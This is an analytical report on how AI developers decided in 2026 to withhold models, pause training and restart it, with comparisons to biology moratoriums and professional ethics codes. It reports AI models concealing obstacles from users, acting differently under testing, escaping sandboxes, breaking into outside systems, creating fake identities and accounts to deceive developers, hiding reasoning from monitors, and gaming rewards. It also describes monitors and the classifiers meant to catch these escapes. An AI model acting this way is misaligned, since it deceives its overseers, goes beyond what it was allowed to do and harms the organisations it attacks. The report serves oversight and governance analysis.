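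That warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had cancelled one round of training but had said it would keep using the same base model for later versions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this fault "blocker deception" and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

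OpenAI thus released a model with some of the dishonesty that had led it to drop the previous one. The fault may have been much milder, and failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But OpenAI's statement to journalists about "the bar" doesn't show how much deception the company will accept. If it had published the level at which it rejected GPT-6.1, along with GPT-6.2's results on the same tests, outsiders could have judged whether it applied the same standard to both.

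### Publicity and privilege

Critics have doubted the motives behind such decisions since GPT-2, when some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that it is powerful. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to say this about GPT-6.1 and accepted that executives' hyperbole has helped the industry. But many people who work on AI sincerely believe that it is dangerous, and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The timing was also poor for a publicity stunt, since OpenAI cancelled the model the day before its annual developer conference and users had responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic.

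These replies make pure publicity an unlikely explanation, although a sincere decision can still bring good publicity. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were preparing to go public that summer, so they had reasons both to appear careful and to release quickly. Outsiders can learn more from the evidence a company publishes than from guesses about its motives. OpenAI published detailed test results when it restricted Astra, but much less evidence when it dropped GPT-6.1.

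The charge of privilege is harder to answer. When a developer chooses who gets its strongest model, it gives those organisations an advantage over their competitors and makes them dependent on its goodwill. They may also be its best customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so its testers are in the market it most wants to win. Companies that run important infrastructure have the most to protect, so putting them last would make no sense. But small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used free software also need protection, and neither group is an obvious sales prospect.

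A developer can answer this charge by publishing the conditions for joining, giving reasons when it refuses an applicant, and reserving places for defenders who cannot pay. Someone outside the sales department should choose the members. Naming them would also help, although a few may have good security reasons to stay anonymous.

Jackson's objection is more basic: he objects to a private company making the decision at all. He credits OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 but calls it "idiotic" to rely on frontier developers to keep making such choices when they have every financial reason not to. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Barez and other experts also asked for independent oversight. A government could make mistakes too, and might favour its own agencies when granting access, but it would not lose sales by blocking a release.

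### When a delay pays

An example with invented numbers shows the financial reason for delaying a release. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cause harm worth 10,000 if the company released the model to everyone. The expected harm is 2% of 10,000, or 200. If the flaw exists, further tests would have a 50% chance of finding it, and the company would then fix it, so testing would prevent 100 of the expected harm. Delaying the release for these tests would cost 60, counting both lost sales and whatever users miss. Society would therefore gain 40 from the delay.

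Now suppose the company bears the full cost of the delay but only a tenth of the harm. Waiting saves it 10 and costs it 60, so it releases the model. It would still release if its customers bore half the cost of the delay, because waiting would then save it 10 and cost it 30. If it bears the full cost of the delay, it has a financial reason to wait only when it also bears more than 60% of the harm.

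A staged release can do better than testing if real use exposes flaws that tests miss. Suppose the company first releases the model to a tenth of its users, and their use reveals the flaw 60% of the time. If it does, the company withdraws the model and the harm stops at 1,000. The other nine tenths of users have to wait, which is a loss of 54.

| Decision | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
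|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 200 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Test first | 100 | 60 | 160 | 70 |
| Admit a tenth of users first | 92 | 54 | 146 | 63 |

Society does best with the staged release and worst with the immediate one, but the company does best with the immediate release. Staging has an advantage only if the model can be withdrawn, so the advantage disappears with open weights. It also disappears if the first tenth of users can do most of the damage, as a handful of criminals with a capable hacking model might.

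The example also shows when to stop testing. If the model passes the first round, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 2% to about 1%, and the expected harm falls to about 101. A second, equally good and independent round would prevent about 50 of that harm, but the delay would cause another 60, so society should now accept the release. If defenders urgently need the model, releasing it even sooner might be justified, because the first round does more harm than good once its delay causes more than 100 in harm.

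Real developers don't know these numbers, and the chance of a flaw is the hardest to estimate. But if a company writes down its guesses before deciding, a reviewer can dispute them. At a cost of 60, the first round of tests is worthwhile for society as long as the chance of a flaw is above 1.2%. The company and its reviewer could then argue about whether the chance is above that figure, which is easier to settle than whether the model is "safe".

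### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026 some employees of the leading developers doubted that their next models should be released at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills does not name the sources or quantify "many", but neither company denied in its reply that the problem was serious.

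A serious argument for keeping such a model internal is that a company can watch its own staff more closely than hundreds of millions of strangers, some of whom will be criminals. The company could still share some of the benefits. Some people propose that companies sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on the model without giving everyone access to it. Unreleased models have already produced results that outsiders can use, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

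But withholding a model protects people mainly from its users. It protects them much less from a model that acts against instructions, as happened in the worst known incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in an evaluation inside OpenAI, which had switched off the safeguards its public products used at the time. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, the released version posed less risk to the public than the one being tested internally.

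Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility starts in training. Jain had said much the same when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, arguing that development must be safe whether a model is inside the company or with its users. OpenAI's spokesperson gave Mills a narrower reply, saying that new safety requirements could slow releases, which does not address the concern about models already in use inside the company. OpenAI's practice is better than that reply suggests, because since Astra it has monitored internal use and required an alignment test before staff can use such a model.

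Monitoring may not be enough for the models now causing concern. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people checking it. If so, a company that keeps a model in-house because it cannot control the model would be relying on the kind of oversight the model is best able to evade.

When a company doesn't release a model, fewer outsiders can find its faults. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the released version of Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real, Jackson reports. Based on its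 own tests, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The institute can test unreleased models when a company lets it, but thousands of independent researchers and customers cannot.

A company that keeps a model internal also keeps the model's advantages to itself. Its staff can use the model to build the next one, while competitors, customers and governments know little about what it can do. A developer might say it is holding the model back for safety and gain more from exclusive use than it would have earned from sales. The developer would not be showing restraint in that case, because it would have given up nothing overall.

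Developers should therefore decide separately whether to use a model internally, before staff connect it to anything important. The people who decide should have the same evidence they would want before a public release, and should know how many copies will run, which systems those copies can reach and who can turn them off. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills doubt that anyone can fix the problem of control in time, and think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

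## Pausing training or research, and starting again

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so they can halt the run, use the computers for other work and later continue from a saved copy. They can also go back to an older copy and discard whatever the model has learned since. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 its staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these behaviors and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

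A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training, research, internal use or release. A pause that lasts for weeks, involves hundreds of people and reduces a company's lead is much harder to arrange than a three-day pause to make a correction.

### What a usable pause must settle

A pause needs a trigger. An accident is the easiest one to recognise, but by then the harm has happened. A worrying test result can come earlier, though staff may disagree about what it means. A company can also require approval before every large run, so that training doesn't start until someone justifies it, and preventing a run doesn't depend on anyone raising an alarm.

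Developers need to define the scope of a pause carefully because "training" covers many activities. Reinforcement learning can continue during a halt to pretraining, and researchers can still improve their methods on small runs if only the largest are halted. Narrow halts are less disruptive and spare useful safety work, but they also make it easier to continue risky work under another name.

Someone must have the authority to halt every team the pause covers, and staff need to know what to do in the meantime, or they may spend it preparing to go faster afterwards. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but they gave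 the teams a better target than a fixed date would have.

The hardest question is what would justify starting again. OpenAI faced it in the summer of 2026, after a model built for long tasks got around its sandbox during internal use. The company withdrew the model and built new monitoring, then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access to the model.

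This was a meaningful test because the monitoring could have failed it. But OpenAI published no figure for how much the monitoring had to catch, and the test covered only misbehaviour it already knew about. OpenAI described the restart on 20 July, one day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had switched these safeguards off for the evaluation that led to the break-in, so they offered no protection there, despite their success in the replays.

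A company could instead require a safety case before work resumes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to the setting in which people will use the system. This matters for a restart, because an argument that a model is safe to train without internet access does not cover training with it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

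Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the work has stopped. A company's scheduling records show which jobs its computers ran, so an inspector with access to them could confirm that a particular run had stopped. The inspector would find it harder to confirm that engineers had not started a similar run under another name or moved their experiments to rented machines.

### The two pauses of summer 2026

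OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, along with early signs that Astra might be Critical | Unauthorised access during hacking tests |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; larger runs for longer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models, for several weeks |
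| Who ordered it | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Work in the meantime | Isolating research computers, widening the monitoring | Building an automatic blocker, reviewing past evaluations |
| Condition for restarting | New safety and security requirements, with no published pass mark | Blocker in place, plus manual review of some tasks |
| Outside check that work had stopped | None announced | None announced |

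Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, a broader step than its two-week pause. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then reviewed the halted work item by item. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI used them to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

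The new safeguards included stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that breaking into one service would not by itself give a model internet access. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Its new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more resource-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

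Anthropic's pause was narrower than some coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said the pause covered only higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the result. Developers train on many environments at once, so they can remove the risky ones and continue the rest of the training. Anthropic also paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and, briefly, its own hacking tests.

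During the pause Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. If a model loses reward whenever the classifier catches it, training may favour attempts the classifier misses, so Anthropic adapted the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Staff also searched records of recent internal evaluations. They found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox tools to reach outside systems, but they did find that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better classifier.

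Both companies disclosed more about their safeguards than about the pauses. OpenAI gave the date of the restart but not the dates of the two-week halt, and Anthropic did not say how many environments it had stopped or what share of its training they made up. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much either company gave up. Neither company published the evidence that persuaded it to restart. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. However, METR was examining the incidents, not whether training had stopped.

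### Ad hoc, and after the harm

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing. A commentator who posts as Roon linked the pauses to that summer's employee letter on slowing AI development, and hoped that next time companies would act before "any absurd loss of control events".

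The charge that the pauses were ad hoc is largely fair. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework required a halt to development once a model was rated Critical, and the company gave Astra's possible Critical rating as one reason for slowing down. But it restarted its large run before deciding on the rating, and the framework did not define the Critical standard that new safeguards had to meet before work could resume. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. That is plausible, since OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, although the measures came after the break-in.

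In April 2026, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Its engineers had been creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that models could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could use it in another run.

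The April freeze had a clearer restart test than either summer pause, because staff had to approve each environment individually. It still did not prevent the later trouble. A company that pauses before an accident can fix only the weaknesses it thinks to look for, and Anthropic admits that its wider security effort that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

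OpenAI restarted its large run in August but paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The requirements it had met in August therefore did not prevent another breach, although this one seems much less serious than the first.

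The second restart, announced on 23 October, had a more demanding test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline training environments and then had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. This kind of test is more informative than a checklist of installed protections because it can expose weaknesses the engineers did not expect. OpenAI could make it more useful by stating in advance how long the attacks must fail before training may resume.

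On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's most recent pause, which delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This addresses the complaint about timing and provides work to do during the pause. However, Anthropic tied the restart to a date, and the security work may not be finished by then. Because the delay is "at least" six weeks, the company could wait longer.

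### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped risky work several times, and their pauses are the usual comparison for AI.

| Work | Length | Who held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | About seven months | Biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 scientists | A conference replaced the halt with containment rules |
| H5N1 bird flu transmission, 2012–13 | One year, after a planned 60 days | 39 leading flu researchers and their laboratories | Researchers declared it over where national rules were in place |
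| Making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | Three years and two months | The US government, as funder | A new review of projects before funding |

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

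About 140 people, mostly biologists and some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and set precautions for each, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They kept a ban on a few kinds of experiment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

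Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. He and Maxine Singer, another organiser, argued that the open process had helped science avoid restrictive laws. But the historian Susan Wright argued that scientists had kept wider questions out of public hands by defining the problem as one of laboratory containment, which they could manage themselves. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. People also dispute whether the halt was necessary. By the late 1970s many biologists thought the original fears exaggerated, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it.

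The bird flu pause began after two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, both men and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. The discussions took longer, and the pause lasted until January 2013. Researchers who depended on US funding had to wait a little longer for the US rules. Supporters of the pause credit it with giving governments time to write safety and funding rules. But the researchers whose work was in dispute decided when to stop and when to resume. Both groups also published their results during the pause, so it did not keep the methods from spreading.

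In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly in mammals, and asked researchers to stop existing work voluntarily. It acted after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The pause at first affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10, some because the work might help against MERS. Meanwhile the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and its advisers spent two years on recommendations.

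The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Supporters could point to a new written procedure. Critics objected that the reviewers worked in secret, and the public learned only in 2019 that they had approved two bird flu projects. The review covered only research funded by the department, so a privately funded laboratory could go ahead without it.

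### What AI developers share with the biologists

The 1974 scientists resembled today's AI developers in some ways. They understood the technology better than any regulator, stood to gain from continuing, and could not reliably estimate the danger. In both 1974 and 2012, the work was concentrated among a fairly small group of biologists who hoped to avoid harsher government rules. Like the biologists, AI developers see containment as a way to resume work after a pause.

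Other conditions also made a pause easier in biology. A few public agencies paid for much of the research and could stop paying, while investors fund AI developers and expect them to grow. Biologists also had to publish to get credit for a discovery, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it to benefit. An AI company can train a model in secret and profit from using it internally. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974 (Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded in 1976), so researchers lost some priority but no market share during the seven-month delay.

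Biologists could also describe the experiments they wanted to stop in a sentence or two. An AI developer cannot easily halt just the dangerous part of training, because the same reinforcement learning run can make a model better at repairing software, attacking it and doing office work. Containment also differs, because OpenAI's models searched for weaknesses in their enclosures and found some, which weakened bacteria do not do. AI developers would therefore have to repeat their containment tests with each stronger model, whereas biologists could loosen their rules as experience reassured them.

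The US funding pause had problems with its scope and exemptions, but the government, not the laboratories, decided when funding could resume, and it published a procedure for deciding. The summer pauses of 2026 lacked this arrangement. A developer could copy part of it by giving an outside body the final say on a restart, although the developer would have to grant that power itself.

### The letter of 2023

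The best-known call to pause AI training came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

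The letter specified more about the pause than its critics usually acknowledge. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and for a government moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. But the letter gave no way to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, did not say who would verify the pause, and set no test for restarting beyond general confidence that the risks were manageable.

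No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. The same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models for serious dangers before release, but did not promise to stop training.

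Amodei still considers the letter premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them for alignment risks felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Ball discusses, Amodei (2026) says that AI companies must now slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up.

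He has a good case that GPT-4 did not justify an emergency halt. But the letter also asked companies to agree on safety rules before they needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still working out how to contain and monitor their training environments, after accidents had happened. Six months of work on that in 2023 might not have produced the right technical answers, since the models were so different, but it could have settled who orders a halt and who must approve a restart.

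### Objections to pausing

A pause can delay research that would make AI safer. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports this objection, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, and researchers who never build them cannot study it. Some safety experiments also require training. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, and, to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. Models without this training behaved much better. The experiment gave Anthropic evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous, and a halt to all training would have prevented it.

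The objection is strong against a total halt but weak if the halt covers only work to make models more capable, because researchers in 2026 still had much to learn from existing models. Exempting safety work creates a loophole, since a company may also learn from a safety experiment how to make its models more capable. Someone other than the researcher who wants the exemption should therefore decide whether it applies.

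Critics also worry that AI capabilities could jump suddenly after a pause. If a company keeps buying chips and improving its methods during the pause, it can restart with a much larger training run, and its next model may be a bigger step than anyone has prepared for. The size of the jump depends on which activities stop. To use invented numbers, suppose the effective computing power behind a developer's best model normally doubles three times a year, once because the company buys chips and twice because its researchers find better methods. Each doubling then represents four months of normal progress.

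| What stops for a year | Progress stored up by the restart | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Three doublings | None |
| Large runs and research on methods | One doubling | Eight months |
| Large runs, research and chip purchases | None | Twelve months |

The first row is the worst outcome because the company ends up where it would have been anyway, but gets there in one jump. The row slightly overstates the problem, since researchers learn some things only from large runs and the first new run takes time. A developer can reduce the jump by limiting research along with training. It can also restart in stages, with a smaller run and a round of tests before it uses all of its new chips.

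The charge that short pauses are mostly symbolic rests on similar reasoning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of its research continues. The model behind this figure is uncertain, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay. He expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use each new model to help develop the next. This slows every step of development instead of delaying a single run. Amodei has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day period. Lifland estimates that applying it to every improvement from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

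*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since Anthropic may lose customers and prestige over six weeks even if the pause hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. The pause is also meant to put better security in place before the new model's weights exist, which neither figure measures. If Anthropic achieves that by January, the pause will have been useful even if it slows the field by only two days. For others to judge whether it has, the company would have to publish what it set out to fix and what it had fixed when training began. Lifland adds that a short waiting period is good practice for a longer one.

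Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about stopping altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely if they slow down enough. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He would resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

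They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control much more capable systems, and no pause so far has been long enough to test this. Amodei has promised to stop if he changes his mind, and that promise would be easier to assess if Anthropic stated what evidence would change it.

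## Professional codes and the duty to object

Amodei's promise to stop depends on one chief executive's judgement, whereas every practitioner in medicine and engineering has a duty to object that an employer cannot cancel.

### What makes a code bind

A professional code binds people mainly because they can lose the right to practise if they break it. A British doctor must hold a licence from the General Medical Council, and a tribunal can suspend or strike off anyone who falls far below the council's standards. Those standards require doctors to put patients first and to speak up when a colleague or hospital policy endangers a patient. American states license engineers who approve designs for public structures. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design.

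A licence also helps people refuse. The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. If a manager overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. An engineer under pressure to approve an unsafe bridge can reply that signing could end their career, and any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

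Most American engineers work without a licence, however, because states generally exempt people who design a manufacturer's products. AI researchers have weaker arrangements still.

| | Medicine | Engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | Required | Required for some work, such as approving public structures | None |
| Body that can end a career | Medical boards and tribunals | State boards, for licensed engineers | None |
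| Duty that outranks the employer | To patients | To the public | To the public, but only in voluntary codes |

### The codes that AI researchers have

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. Members must report signs that a system might cause harm, and may need to go outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing. The code also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. Under a clause on machine learning, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it often or not deploy it. Read strictly, that clause would rule out releasing such a system and never testing it again. But a frontier developer's staff need not join the ACM, and the society's heaviest penalty is expulsion.

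The engineering society IEEE has a similar code, under which members promise to disclose dangers to the public promptly. The ACM and IEEE's Computer Society also wrote a joint code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Its preamble acknowledges that without details, "the aspirations can become high sounding but empty". *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites findings that such codes often lack guidance people can act on. Companies can then use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

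An engineer who has promised to avoid harm still doesn't know which test result should make them refuse to start a training run. Safety frameworks contain more of that detail, but they apply to companies. So a professional code could require members to refuse work that breaches their employer's published framework.

AI researchers drew up principles in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. The Future of Life Institute organised the meeting and kept only statements that at least 90% of participants supported. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles include calls for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and for strict controls on AI that improves itself. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. There was no body to interpret the principles and no penalty for ignoring them.

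Academic conferences can penalize authors by rejecting their papers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began asking authors to describe how their work might affect society. It later added a checklist and a code of ethics, and reviewers can refer papers to ethics specialists. Rejection matters much less to a company that never intended to publish how it trained its best model than to a doctoral student who needs publications.

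### An oath or a licence

In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, drafted an oath for AI practitioners modelled on the one doctors take. An oath takes little effort to adopt and may make it easier to remind colleagues of what they promised, but by itself it gives nobody the power to investigate a breach.

A licence would supply that power. (Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023 that a government agency license the most capable AI systems, but his proposal concerned companies, not individual researchers.) Supporters of licensing individuals can argue that it would give employees a strong reason to refuse dangerous work and give the public somewhere to complain. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field too immature for a licence to improve software. That objection is stronger for frontier AI, where experts have no settled way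 to show that a model is safe. An examiner could test whether a candidate knew current methods, but the public might take the licence as proof that those methods work.

Licensing could also keep out talented people who come from mathematics or physics, and companies could move the work to places that don't require a licence. Demand for licences may also be low. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, and only 81 people had taken it by the time the organisers dropped it in 2019.

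These objections are persuasive against licensing everyone who trains a model, but weaker against licensing only the few people who approve a risk report or a restart after an accident. Engineering already works this way. Many unlicensed people may help design a bridge, but a licensed engineer must sign the plans. A disciplinary board could then check whether the signatory had read the evidence and answered objections to the approval, even if nobody could yet say exactly what makes a model safe.

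### Does reading a code change what people do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

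Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The scenarios came from recent scandals, developers' questions on an online forum and an earlier study of business students. One resembled the Volkswagen case, in which diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an inspection. Volkswagen engineers had raised objections with their managers but had not gone to the authorities.

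The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The study is too small to show that codes have no effect. With groups of about 50, and if people would otherwise split evenly, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. A gap like that can arise by chance when researchers compare 11 scenarios, and it was not significant after they corrected for this. But the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The comparison group also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment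 measured what a code adds to such a reminder. The researchers tracked whether students opened the full code, but not whether professionals did. Participants also could not lose a job or a licence, and codes in medicine get much of their force from that risk.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards about news stories had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that knowing about the scandal changed their choice. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they can connect a choice to a real case and its consequences. A frontier developer could test this by training some teams with detailed accounts of the 2026 break-ins and others with a list of principles.

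No one appears to have directly replicated the result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it alongside a study of start-up-like companies, where developers sometimes worried about ethics but had no clear way to act on their worries. Several experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

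### Rules for models are a different thing

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models and invited comments for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its four constraints forbid models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

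The developer has to train the model to follow a code like this and then check whether it does, because licences and disciplinary hearings cannot enforce it. Checking is difficult if the model behaves differently during tests.

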